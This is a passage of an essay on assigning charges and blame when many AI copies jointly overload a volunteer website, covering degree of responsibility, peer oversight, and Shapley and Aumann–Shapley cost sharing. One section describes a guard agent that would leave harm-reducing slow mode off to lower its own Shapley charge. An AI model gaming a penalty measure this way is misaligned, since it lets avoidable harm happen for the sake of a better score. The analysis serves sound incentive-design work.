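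About 131 million people voted in that election, so the average chance was roughly two divided by the number of voters. This is closer to the shared-probability case than to the independent one. Forecasters never know exactly what share of voters favours each candidate, and this uncertainty makes a near-tie far more likely than it would be if each voter chose independently with a known probability. Budolfson uses voting as an example of a near-zero chance, citing models in which one candidate reliably leads, though he grants that voters may not have information that reliable. Hedden thinks polls make voting different from buying chicken, because voters can use them to estimate how far they are from the threshold.

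Toby Ord, a philosopher quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), found a lower limit on the chance that one vote decides an election. It can be calculated from the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning, without a detailed forecast. It assumes only that the probabilities for a candidate's share of the vote rise to a single peak and then fall. Unless the result is a foregone conclusion, the chance can't be much lower than one in the number of voters. The total value of electing the better candidate grows with the number of citizens, so a vote can be worth casting even in a large election, where it is less likely to decide the result.

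Similar reasoning gives a minimum charge for the website. If the designer's probability distribution for the number of other copies that act has a single peak, at 399 or higher, then no number from 0 to 399 is more likely than 399. There are 400 such numbers, so the chance that exactly 399 others act is at least 1/400 of the chance that at most 399 do. If the designer thinks there is a 10% chance that at most 399 others will act, each copy has at least a 1 in 4,000 chance of being pivotal, and the expected charge is at least $0.25. If the designer instead puts the chance of at most 399 at 24%, the minimum is $0.60, the value of an errand.

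The minimum doesn't apply if the probabilities have two peaks. Copies of one model may well produce two peaks, because the same instructions could lead nearly all of them to visit the website or nearly all to leave it alone.

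## Grading responsibility when fewer copies would have sufficed

If a copy is certain that the other 999 will act, its expected charge is $0, because its own action cannot change the outcome. Computer scientists have proposed a measure of responsibility that stays above zero in this case. It is based on how many other copies would have had to behave differently before this copy's action could change the outcome, and it falls as that number rises.

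### Causes that become decisive after other changes

The measure rests on a definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It starts from the but-for test but allows other facts to change first. An event A is a cause of an outcome B if:

- A and B both happened.
- There are changes to other facts after which B would not happen without A.
- After those changes, B would still happen with A, even if any of the steps between A and B went back to how they actually were.
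- A contains no superfluous detail.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern 2004) illustrates the definition with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy is not a cause under the but-for test. She is a cause under the definition because, if Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have broken only if she threw. Billy is not a cause, even though the bottle would have broken only if he threw had Suzy not thrown. His rock never actually hit the bottle. If Suzy does not throw and that fact is held fixed, the bottle survives even though Billy throws, so he fails the third condition.

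If all 1,000 requests reach the website at once, each copy is a cause of the outage, because its request would have decided whether the site failed if 600 of the others had not been sent. If the requests arrive one at a time and the site fails at the 400th, the last 600 copies, like Billy, are not causes, because their requests arrived after the site had failed.

### The degree of responsibility

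Chockler and Halpern gave each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it pivotal. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before any one vote is pivotal, so each voter has degree 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six voters who backed the winner has degree 1. After a 1,001–0 win, each voter has degree 1/501.

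When 1,000 copies act in the website example, k is 600, so each copy's degree is 1/601. When n copies act and n is at least 400, the degree is 1/(n − 399). The table shows the charges that result if a designer multiplies the degree by the $1,000 loss.

| Copies acting | Degree of each | Charge per copy | Sum of charges | Average charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | $1,000 | $400,000 | $2.50 |
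| 401 | 1/2 | $500 | $200,500 | $2.49 |
| 500 | 1/101 | $9.90 | about $4,950 | $2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1/601 | $1.66 | about $1,664 | $1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1/9,601 | $0.10 | about $1,042 | $0.10 |

The degrees of responsibility of 1,000 copies sum to about 1.66, so they are not shares of the loss. As more copies join, the total charge falls towards $1,000 without reaching it, and each copy's charge falls towards zero. A penalty based on the degree therefore becomes too small to deter a copy once enough others are acting. If each errand is worth $0.60, the charge falls below that value once 2,066 copies act.

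This is less of a defect than it seems. When 1,000 copies act, the smallest group that could have prevented the outage by staying away has 601 members. Each member's share of the $1,000 this would have saved the volunteers is about $1.66. The 601 errands are worth only $360.60, so a charge of $1.66 rightly discourages them. When 3,000 copies act, 2,601 of them would have to stay away to prevent the outage, and their errands are worth $1,560.60. Each copy pays about $0.38 and goes ahead, which is the better result for everyone taken together. The average charge can get this wrong. With 1,800 copies it is about $0.56, so they all go ahead, although giving up 1,401 errands worth $840.60 would have saved $1,000.

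The charge creates odd incentives near the threshold, though. When a 401st copy joins, it halves the charge on each of the other 400 without repairing the website. An operator that adds up the penalties on all its copies would lower the total by sending one more.

The degree of responsibility also applies only to outcomes that either happen or don't. On the proportional curve, every copy is pivotal for the outcome "the harm is exactly $1,000", so each would pay $1,000 for adding $1. Grading each dollar separately still overcharges. The last dollar of harm needed all 1,000 copies, so each has degree 1 for it. For the dollar before that, the degree is 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. These add up to a charge of about $7.49 per copy, or about $7,485 in total for $1,000 of harm.

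The degree also depends on what counts as one change. Chockler and Halpern point out that after the 11–0 win, a voter's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2 if a single variable represents the other ten voters, because changing that variable once is enough. Similarly, recording the other 999 copies as a single fleet variable would raise the remaining copy's charge from $1.66 to $500. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving variables different weights, but a weight of 999 for the fleet produces a degree of 1/1,000, not 1/601.

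They also noted that a voter's degree of responsibility is 1 after both a 1–0 win and a 100–99 win, though a voter in the larger election might reasonably feel less responsible. Halpern was working on another definition, based on the Shapley value, to distinguish such cases.

### Blame when a copy doesn't know how many others will act

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

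For the website, charges based on blame are larger than charges based on the chance of being pivotal, because blame also counts the cases where 400 or more other copies act, though at a lower rate.

| What the copy believes about the other 999 | Expected charge | Blame × $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any number from 0 to 999 is equally likely to act | $1 | about $6.98 |
| Each acts independently with probability 0.5 | almost $0 | about $10 |
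| All are certain to act | $0 | $1.66 |

The first blame figure is the loss multiplied by (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/601)/1,000. In the second case, the total is likely to be about 500, so roughly 100 other copies would have to act differently before this one became pivotal.

Blame can depend on what an agent should have known. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's blame is 0 given what he knew, but high if he ought to have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. Similar reasoning applies to a copy that could have looked up how many others were active but did not.

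The calculation also changes once the outcome is known. In another example, Joe sprays his corn field with an insecticide that raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs Glenn $300. Before anyone knows whether Glenn will catch a cold, the expected cost of the spraying is $30. If Glenn catches one, there is a one in three chance that he would not have caught it without the spray, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3 and he is charged $100. Charging $100 in the 30% of cases where Glenn falls ill also comes to $30 on average. A designer could therefore use either method but should not charge a copy under both.

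### Do people judge responsibility this way?

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, compared the degree of responsibility with people's judgments. In an earlier experiment they reviewed, participants played a game in teams of four and rated each player's responsibility for the result. When more players had succeeded than the team needed, each one got less credit. People don't seem to be simply dividing a fixed amount of credit, because in another experiment they reviewed, a player's blame depended on which teammate had succeeded, even though the number of players who failed stayed the same. A player who failed got less blame if the teammate's success had made his own unnecessary, and more if the team had needed both.

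For their new experiment, Lagnado and colleagues recruited 40 people online to judge contestants in an imaginary game show. Each contestant had to click a moving dot often enough in a limited time. Some challenges required every team member to succeed, some required only one success, and some combined the two rules. Before the game, participants rated how critical a contestant was, and afterwards they rated how responsible the contestant was for the result.

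With the rules of the challenge held constant, the average responsibility rating was 48 when two other results would have had to change to make the player pivotal and 58 when one would have. In two situations where the player was already pivotal, the averages were 82 and 90. But people also cared about how critical the player had been. In two situations where the degree was 1/2, the ratings were 25 for a player whose success had been less critical and 66 for one whose success had been more critical. Ratings could even go against the degree. When everyone on a team failed, people held a player more responsible if all of them had needed to succeed than if one success would have been enough, although that player alone could have changed the result only in the second case.

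The degree of responsibility alone correlated with the ratings at 0.77, and combining it with how critical the player was raised this to 0.90. The simple but-for test reached 0.74. The two measures made almost the same predictions across the situations in the experiment, so the overall fit is weak evidence of whether people grade responsibility by distance from being pivotal. The ratings of 48 and 58 are better evidence, but the difference between them is small.

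Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum tested more situations in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*. They showed 208 people the results of votes by committees of three or five Democrats and Republicans. They varied the members' parties, the number of votes a policy needed, which party supported it and who voted for it. Each participant saw 17 of the 170 resulting situations and rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible a member was for the policy passing or failing.

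Members were rated more responsible the closer they came to being pivotal, and also when they voted unexpectedly, either against most of the committee or against their own party. In the full statistical model, going from a degree of 0 to 1 added about 15 points, while going from nobody voting the same way to everybody doing so subtracted about 27. The model explained 62% of the variation in average ratings.

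If people judged AI copies in the same way, they would give each of the 1,000 copies very little responsibility, because each is far from pivotal and does the same as all the others. But no member of these committees was more than four changes from being pivotal, so it is unclear whether people would distinguish 60 changes from 600. The ratings are also only evidence of what people find fair, and a charge can seem fair but still fail to prevent an outage.

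### Outcomes with no responsible agent, or too many

Pavel Naumov and several co-authors have worked with a stricter idea, which they call counterfactual responsibility. An agent is responsible for a harmful outcome only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. The leave-one-out charge, by contrast, takes the others' actual choices as given. Counterfactual responsibility also doesn't come in degrees, so it can't grade one agent as more responsible than another.

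Jiang and Naumov's *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes two ways in which a decision mechanism, the rules that turn agents' choices into an outcome, can fail to make individuals accountable. If a harmful outcome occurs and no agent is responsible, there is a responsibility gap. If more than one agent is responsible, there is diffusion of responsibility, and each can blame the others. For example, if two factories pollute a river and kill fish that would have survived pollution from only one, either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible.

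Who is responsible can depend on the order of decisions. Suppose Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition in which each team must present a woman and a man in the same colour. Each chooses red, white or blue without consulting the others, and they are disqualified because they arrive in three different colours. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so none of them is responsible, which leaves a responsibility gap. Now suppose they choose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, and again arrive in three different colours. If Ann chose first, Bob and Charles could each have matched her, so both are responsible. If Ann chose last, she alone is responsible.

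Changing the order of decisions does not always help. In many US states, a death row prisoner receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses first, the governor cannot overrule it, but the board could not have guaranteed clemency by agreeing, because the governor might still have refused. So neither is responsible, and the same is true if the governor decides first.

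Checking a mechanism for these faults is hard. To rule out a gap, a designer has to show that for every harmful combination of choices, some agent had an option that would have prevented the harm whatever choices came later. Jiang and Naumov proved that this problem is complete for the complexity class Π₃, meaning it is as hard as any problem with this pattern of "for every, there is some, for every". Checking that there is no diffusion is complete for Π₂, which has one layer fewer. Surprisingly, checking for both faults at once is also only Π₂-complete. Computer scientists do not expect a fast general method for either class.

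These results concern the hardest cases, with the mechanism written as a compact formula, but the website example can be worked out by hand. Suppose the 1,000 copies decide in turn and each sees all the earlier decisions. A copy can be sure of preventing the outage only if at least 600 copies before it have held back. If more than 400 copies act, no copy was ever in that position, so nobody is responsible. If exactly 400 act, the responsible copies are those that acted after the 600th copy held back, and there may be none. If all 1,000 copies act, a charge based on this definition would be $0 for each of them, the same as the leave-one-out charge.

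Avoiding diffusion also has a drawback, because it can require giving one agent full control. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) covers mechanisms in which agents act one after another and see all earlier choices. It proves that two agents can avoid diffusion only if one of them is a dictator, able to bring about any outcome alone. With more agents, the mechanism must be an "elected dictatorship", in which the agents' choices always lead to a point where one agent can decide everything. The theorem doesn't cover simultaneous votes by paper ballot. For the website, a single program that chose which copies could send requests would be such a dictator, and it would be solely responsible for any outage.

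### Six factories and peer oversight

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat shared responsibility as a safeguard. A mechanism has k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. With two-oversight, one faulty or malicious agent cannot cause harm unless another agent also fails to prevent it.

In the main example, six factories stand around three lakes. The factories act in order, and each must dump one load of waste into one of the two lakes it can reach. Four factories can reach each lake, and the fish in a lake die only if all four dump there. If a single AI agent decides for all the factories, it can always spread the waste evenly, so it alone is responsible if any fish die.

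Now suppose three agents share the decisions. One decides for factories 1 and 4, another for 2 and 5, and the third for 3 and 6. If the first three factories dump one load in each lake, no lake can receive more than two further loads, so the fish are safe. Otherwise, one lake has received two loads, and the fish can die only there. Two of the remaining three factories can reach that lake, and different agents decide for them. Either agent can save the fish by choosing another lake, so if the fish die, both are responsible.

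Two agents are enough for the same protection if one decides for factories 1 to 3 and the other for factories 4 to 6. Each can prevent the harm by spreading its own three loads evenly. Mohsen and Naumov proved more generally that if some division of the decisions gives k-oversight, then some division among just k agents does too. They also gave an algorithm that finds such a division, or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the mechanism when all its decision points are written out.

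The website's 1,000 requests are harder to divide among controllers. If each copy has one fixed controller and all 1,000 copies act, only a controller with at least 601 copies could have prevented the outage, and there can be at most one such controller. The operator could instead add two monitors and require both to approve every request after the 399th. Either monitor could then prevent the outage by refusing, so both would be responsible if it happened. But if the monitors are copies of the same model, they may make the same mistake, and the second would add little protection.

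## Dividing the total with the Shapley value

For a $1,000 outage, charging each copy its degree of responsibility times the loss would collect about $1,664, and the leave-one-out charge would collect nothing. A designer who needs the charges to cover the volunteers' bill exactly can use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Each copy pays its marginal effect on the loss, averaged over every order in which the copies could have joined.

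### Three operators in six orders

Suppose operators A, B and C run 500, 300 and 200 of the 1,000 copies that visit the website. The website goes down at 400 copies, so A's fleet could cause the outage alone, and B's and C's could cause it together. The leave-one-out charge for each operator is $0, because the other two would have caused the outage without it. Each operator's Shapley value is its average charge over the six orders in which the fleets could arrive if, in each order, the operator whose fleet first brings the count to at least 400 pays the whole $1,000.

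| Order of arrival | Copies after each arrival | Who pays the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 500, 800, 1,000 | A |
| A, C, B | 500, 700, 1,000 | A |
| B, A, C | 300, 800, 1,000 | A |
| B, C, A | 300, 500, 1,000 | C |
| C, A, B | 200, 700, 1,000 | A |
| C, B, A | 200, 500, 1,000 | B |

A pays in four of the six orders, so its charge is 4/6 of $1,000, or about $667. B and C each pay in one order, so each owes about $167. The charges add up to $1,000 because in each order exactly one operator pays the full bill. C owes as much as B despite its smaller fleet, because each pays only when the other has arrived and A has not. On the convex curve, where every extra copy does some harm, the same calculation gives charges of exactly $500 for A, $300 for B and $200 for C.

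For n contributors, the charge to contributor i is

φᵢ = Σ [s! · (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the harm that a group S would do without the others, s is the number of members in S, and the sum runs over every group that excludes i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For example, operator C changes the outcome only when B alone has arrived before it, and the fraction for that group is 1! · 1!/3! = 1/6.

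### The conditions that single it out

Other rules also add up, such as an equal split. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, proved that only the Shapley value meets three conditions:

- The charges add up to the total.
- Contributors that play identical roles pay the same.
- A contributor's charge depends only on what it adds to each possible group, and never falls when those additions rise.

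An equal split of $333 per operator fails the last condition, because an operator whose copies never reached the website would still pay. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists Shapley's own conditions, which included linearity instead. Linearity means that the charges for two harms can be worked out separately and then added.

Young's proof breaks any total into pieces that each belong to one group. The outage has pieces of $1,000 for A, $1,000 for B and C together, and −$1,000 for all three so that the outage isn't counted twice. The members of each group split its piece equally, so A pays $1,000 − $333 = $667, while B and C each pay $500 − $333 = $167. Young also showed that no other division satisfies the conditions. Removing a piece doesn't affect contributors outside its group, so their charges must stay the same. Contributors who belong to every group are interchangeable,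 so they must split the rest equally.

These conditions concern only how to divide a bill. They do not require that the charges lead anyone to behave well, and charges to identical copies often won't.

### Identical copies pay the average

If the 1,000 copies are themselves the contributors and all are alike, equal treatment and adding up already settle the answer. Each pays $1,000/1,000 = $1, whatever the damage curve. The orders show why. A copy is equally likely to arrive in any place from first to 1,000th, so its charge is the average of the 1,000 steps on the curve:

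[D(1) − D(0) + D(2) − D(1) + … + D(1,000) − D(999)] / 1,000 = D(1,000)/1,000 = $1

On the threshold curve, a copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving 400th and paying $1,000. Late arrivals pay more than early ones on the convex curve and less on the saturating curve. A copy's average payment is $1 on all three curves.

For identical copies, the Shapley value equals the average charge, so it has the same faults, such as letting too many copies go ahead on the convex curve.

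The calculation is more useful to a designer when the copies differ. Suppose 800 copies look up opening hours and 200 download old videos. The volunteers have to install a $400 filter if any copy visits and rent $600 of extra bandwidth if any copy downloads videos, so the total is again $1,000. Each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving first and paying for the filter, so its expected payment is $400/1,000 = $0.40. Each video copy also has a 1 in 200 chance of arriving before the other video copies and paying for the bandwidth, which adds $600/200 = $3. The opening-hours copies therefore owe $0.40 each ($320 in total) and the video copies owe $3.40 each ($680 in total).

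If every errand is worth $0.60, the video copies stay away. The remaining 800 copies share the filter at $0.50 each and go ahead, for a net gain of $480 − $400 = $80, which is the best possible result. The average charge of $1 would have deterred all 1,000 copies, while the leave-one-out charge of $0 would have deterred none, for a net loss of $400. The Shapley charges work here because the volunteers' costs are fixed once incurred. If each further copy did more harm than the one before, the charges would be too low again.

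### The link to pivotal probability

A copy's expected charge also came to $1 when all copies shared one unknown probability of acting, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agreement follows from a theorem by the game theorist Guillermo Owen. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out his construction, the multilinear extension, which turns a table of harms for every group into a smooth function:

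f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ v(S) · (product of xⱼ for members of S) · (product of 1 − xⱼ for everyone else)

This is the expected harm when each contributor j joins independently with probability xⱼ. The slope of f with respect to xᵢ is the expected marginal effect of contributor i. Owen proved that the Shapley value is this slope averaged over all the points where everyone has the same probability t, from t = 0 to t = 1:

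φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (t, …, t) dt

In the proof, each of the others joins independently with probability t, so the chance that exactly the members of S join is tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ. The average of this over all t from 0 to 1 is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the same fraction as in the formula for orders. For the three operators, A tips the outcome unless B and C have both joined, so its probability of doing so is 1 − t², which averages 2/3. B tips the outcome if C has joined and A has not, so its probability is t(1 − t), which averages 1/6.

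The Banzhaf index, which John Banzhaf published in 1965 in a critique of weighted voting, gives every group of other contributors the same weight, as if each of them joined independently with probability one half. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains how this differs from the Shapley value using a cube of joining probabilities, with one dimension per contributor. The Shapley value averages a contributor's expected effect along the diagonal from nobody joining to everybody joining, while the Banzhaf index averages it over the whole cube, which gives the same result as using only the centre point.

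The Banzhaf charges for A, B and C are $750, $250 and $250, a total of $1,250 for a $1,000 outage. With 1,000 identical copies, the total charged depends heavily on how harm grows with the number of copies.

| Damage curve | Shapley charge per copy | Banzhaf charge per copy | Sum of Banzhaf charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $1 | $1 | $1,000 |
| Threshold at 400 | $1 | almost $0 | almost $0 |
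| Convex | $1 | $1 | $1,000 |
| Saturating | $1 | about $0.29 | about $289 |

If the website failed at 500 copies instead of 400, the Banzhaf charge would rise to about $25 per copy and the sum of the charges to more than $25,000, because about half of 999 coin tosses usually come up heads.

In the 1970s, the mathematician Philip Straffin derived the Shapley value by drawing one probability of voting yes for all voters, and the Banzhaf index by drawing a separate probability for each voter. In both cases he drew uniformly between 0 and 1. Leech (1989), in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, showed that the separate probabilities for the Banzhaf index can come from any distributions whose average is 1/2. The Shapley value requires the common probability to be uniform. Leech recommends the Shapley version where voters share a set of values and the Banzhaf version where they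 act independently.

Copies with the same weights and instructions are much closer to voters with shared values, so the Shapley value suits them better. But a designer who has watched 79 of 100 test copies send requests no longer thinks every probability of sending one is equally likely. The $1 is still a share of the bill, but that designer can't use it to predict what one more copy will do.

The value has another interpretation that still holds given such knowledge. Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, imagine that contributors decide one after another in a random order, and the pivotal contributor is the one whose decision settles the result either way. For the website, this is the 400th copy to go ahead or the 601st to hold back. A contributor's chance of being pivotal equals its Shapley value exactly when the decisions are exchangeable, meaning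 that the probability of any pattern of decisions depends on how many contributors act and not on which ones.

Exchangeable votes can be strongly correlated. If all 1,000 copies always decide alike and all go ahead, one of them is still the 400th, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that one. Removing that copy would not have saved the website, though, so this interpretation supports dividing the bill equally but doesn't show that any copy made a difference.

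### When better behaviour raises the charge

The website example assumes that each copy either sends requests or does nothing. Agents often have more options, and their early choices affect their later ones. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) measured the total loss as the best reward the agents could have achieved together minus the reward they did achieve. For any group, they asked how much of this loss its members could have avoided by acting as well as possible while everyone else behaved as before. They proved that only the Shapley value meets Young's conditions in this setting too, where agents can be redundant. Young's 1982 proof excluded such cases by assuming that separate groups achieve at least as much together as apart.

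They compared several ways of dividing the blame. Marginal contribution charges each agent the loss that it could have avoided alone. Average participation, their own method, considers every possible group of agents. It divides the loss that each group could have avoided into equal shares for those of its members who matter to at least one group, then averages the results.

| Property | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
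|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges never exceed the total loss | no | yes | no | yes |
| Charges add up to the total loss | no | yes | no | weaker form |
| Equal agents pay the same | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Charge depends only on the agent's marginal contributions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Better behaviour never raises an agent's own charge | yes | no | no | weaker form |

All four methods charge nothing to an agent that makes no difference to any group. None guarantees that a group is charged no more than the harm it could have avoided. A fifth method, max-efficient rationality, does guarantee this. It charges as much of the total as it can within those limits, which is often very little.

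The last row of the table shows the main difficulty with using the Shapley value as a penalty. Suppose a crawler sends too many requests to the website, and a second agent, a guard, can switch the site to a slow mode that itself causes some harm.

| | Guard does nothing | Guard switches on slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler sends too many requests | $100 | $80 |
| Crawler sends few requests | $0 | $60 |

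The crawler does send too many requests, so the guard switches on slow mode, which reduces the harm from $100 to $80 but raises the guard's Shapley charge from $10 to $30. If the guard does nothing, correcting it before the crawler would avoid $20 of harm and correcting it after the crawler would avoid none, so its charge is the average, $10. If it switches on slow mode, correcting it first would avoid nothing, because slow mode is already its best response to this crawler. But if the crawler is corrected first, slow mode still causes $60 of harm that only the guard can remove, so its charge is the average of $0 and $60, which is $30. An agent that minimised its Shapley charge would therefore leave slow mode off, even though this causes $20 more harm.

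Marginal contribution charges the guard $20 for doing nothing and $0 for helping. Average participation also charges the guard less for helping, about $13 instead of $23, but it collects only $73 of the $100 loss in one case and $33 of the $80 loss in the other. Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that any method that collects the whole loss, treats equals equally and charges nothing to agents that make no difference must sometimes charge an agent more for behaving better.

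They tested for this in a gridworld of 64 squares, where one agent steered and another could override it for a penalty of 0.05. Reaching the goal earned 1, and the worst squares carried a penalty of 0.5. The steering agent sometimes followed a policy that treated dangerous squares as ordinary ones, and the overriding agent used a model of its partner to learn when to step in. Marginal contribution and average participation gave the overriding agent the least blame when its model was accurate, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not.

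In a second test, four agents with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 all kept choosing the wrong one of two levels. The team succeeded only if the agents on the right level had enough combined weight. When any single agent could have fixed the failure, marginal contribution charged each of them the full loss, for a total of four times the loss. When the required weight was 7, at least two agents had to change, and marginal contribution charged nothing. Working through the groups shows that the Banzhaf index charged 125% of the loss in that case. Average participation would have charged a third of the loss there, and a fifteenth when all four agents had to change. The Shapley charges added up to the full loss in every case.

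This last weakness would be extreme in the website outage. Preventing the outage takes 601 copies, and fewer than one in a billion of the possible groups of copies are that large, so average participation would charge the 1,000 copies less than a cent in total. The Shapley value is a better choice in this case. The guard's problem doesn't arise, because a copy that sends no requests adds nothing to any group and pays nothing.

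### Charging when the evidence is uncertain

Investigators may not know exactly how each agent behaved. Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed that no agent should then receive more blame than it would if the facts were fully known. They called this rule Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. One way to follow the rule is to calculate the agent's Shapley charge under every behaviour that fits the evidence and use the lowest.

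Suppose the website's logs do not show whether 500 or 1,000 copies took part in the outage. Each copy's Shapley charge is $2 if there were 500 and $1 if there were 1,000, so the rule charges the smaller amount, $1. If only 500 took part, the volunteers recover half their loss. A copy that may not have taken part pays nothing.

In the experiments, calculating charges from a single best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the estimation error. The cautious version never overcharged anyone, but it charged less in total as the error grew. Cautious versions of marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality charged nothing even when the error was small. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that lower penalties can encourage bad behaviour, so the cautious rule protects agents that did nothing wrong but weakens deterrence.

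### Finding a total when the question is blame

The Shapley value divides a fixed sum, such as the volunteers' bill, but blame has no fixed sum, as Parfit pointed out about two murderers of one man. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, suggested first measuring the group's blame and then dividing it among its members.

In their example, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each overfishes too, and the fish die. Each man's own effect on the probability of this was close to zero, so an individual measure assigns him almost no blame. Friedenberg and Halpern instead define the blame of a group as

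δ · (N − c)/N

where δ is how much less likely the harm would have been if the group had coordinated, c is the extra cost of doing so, and N sets how far costs excuse inaction. They use whichever form of coordination gives the highest figure. If no two fishermen speak the same language, c is very large and the group has almost no blame. If they could easily have agreed on fines, the group may have a blame close to 1, and the Shapley value gives each of 100 interchangeable fishermen about 0.01.

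They also worked through an example in which a committee of seven rejected a bill everyone wanted because five members voted no. One of the five thought each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100n, and that changing her own vote would cost another 2,000. The group's blame was 0.390 and hers was 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500, her blame would have been 0.120. If social pressure had raised each chance by only 3n points, the group's blame would have fallen to 0.317, but hers would have risen to 0.079 because her own vote would have mattered more. Even a member who voted yes received 0.022, since she could have put pressure on the others.

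For AI copies, this measure depends on who can coordinate them. If only the designer can tell the copies to limit their visits, every group that includes the designer could have prevented the outage, and no other group could. The Shapley value then assigns all the blame to the designer, and Parfit's later view led to the same conclusion. Copies that could have agreed on a limit among themselves would share some of the blame.

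Some philosophers doubt that group blame can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who in 1968 compared a group to a stew whose flavour comes from how its ingredients combine, so that no single ingredient accounts for a definite part of the flavour. Cooper would probably reject the condition that the shares add up to the total. His objection is weaker for a repair bill, because somebody has to pay it.

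### Estimating the value by sampling

For 1,000 contributors that all differ, the formula has 2⁹⁹⁹ groups to consider, far too many for any computer. Even with four agents, the cautious version of the Shapley value took about 92 seconds to compute in Triantafyllou and colleagues' second test, compared with about 2 seconds for the ordinary version. The calculation is much easier when the copies come in a few kinds. With 800 copies of one kind and 200 of another, only the number of each kind in a group matters, so there are 801 × 201 = 161,001 combinations.

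When there are too many kinds of contributor to compute the Shapley value exactly, the designer can estimate it with Owen's theorem. The designer draws a probability t at random, lets each other contributor join with probability t, and measures the harm with and without the contributor being charged. The average difference over many draws approaches the Shapley value. *DU-Shapley* (2023) uses this procedure as a benchmark for a faster way to value datasets, and *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) uses the same theorem to measure how much each input feature contributes to a model's prediction.

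Outages are hard to sample. On the threshold curve, 999 draws in 1,000 give $0 and the other gives $1,000, for a standard deviation of about $32. Estimating one copy's $1 charge with a standard error of $0.10 would take about 100,000 draws, compared with about 33 on the convex curve.

A designer who knows the threshold can avoid most of this work. When many contributors join at random, their combined load follows a bell curve, and the designer can use its mean and variance to estimate the chance that one more contributor pushes the total past the threshold. *Indices of Power in Optimal IDS Default Configuration* (2011) used this shortcut to estimate both the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index for components of software that detects network intrusions. If every contributor is also tiny compared with the whole, the average along Owen's diagonal becomes a price per unit of load, called the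 Aumann–Shapley price.

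## Aumann–Shapley prices for large populations of small contributors

The 1,000 copies could arrive at the website in 1,000! orders, a number with 2,568 digits, and there are far too many possible orders or groups of copies to check them all.

But when there are many small contributors of only a few types, nearly all the orders look alike. Suppose 800 copies are light users of the website and 200 are heavy users. Halfway through a random order, about 100 of the 500 copies that have arrived will be heavy users, and in 95% of orders the number will be between 88 and 112. With a hundred times as many copies, that range would be ten times narrower relative to the total. In the limit, each copy is an infinitely small part of a continuum. Every order then passes through the same mixtures, with 10% of each type present, then 20%, and so on, so the designer has only one path to follow. Robert Aumann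 and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to such populations in a 1974 book.

Let D(x₁, …, xₘ) be the total harm when x₁ copies of type 1 act, x₂ of type 2, and so on, and let a₁, …, aₘ be the actual numbers. The Aumann–Shapley price of one copy of type i is

pᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂D/∂xᵢ (t·a₁, …, t·aₘ) dt

Here ∂D/∂xᵢ is the marginal harm of type i, the extra harm per copy from adding slightly more of that type while the others stay the same. The price is the average of this marginal harm as every type grows together from nothing (t = 0) to its actual size (t = 1). If each copy pays the price for its type, the charges always add up to D(a) − D(0), the total harm the copies cause together.

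With a single type, the price is again the average charge:

p = ∫₀¹ D′(t·a) dt = [D(a) − D(0)]/a

On the convex curve D = n²/1,000, for example, the marginal harm is n/500 dollars. With 1,000t copies present, the marginal harm is 2t dollars, which averages $1 as t goes from 0 to 1.

### Light and heavy copies

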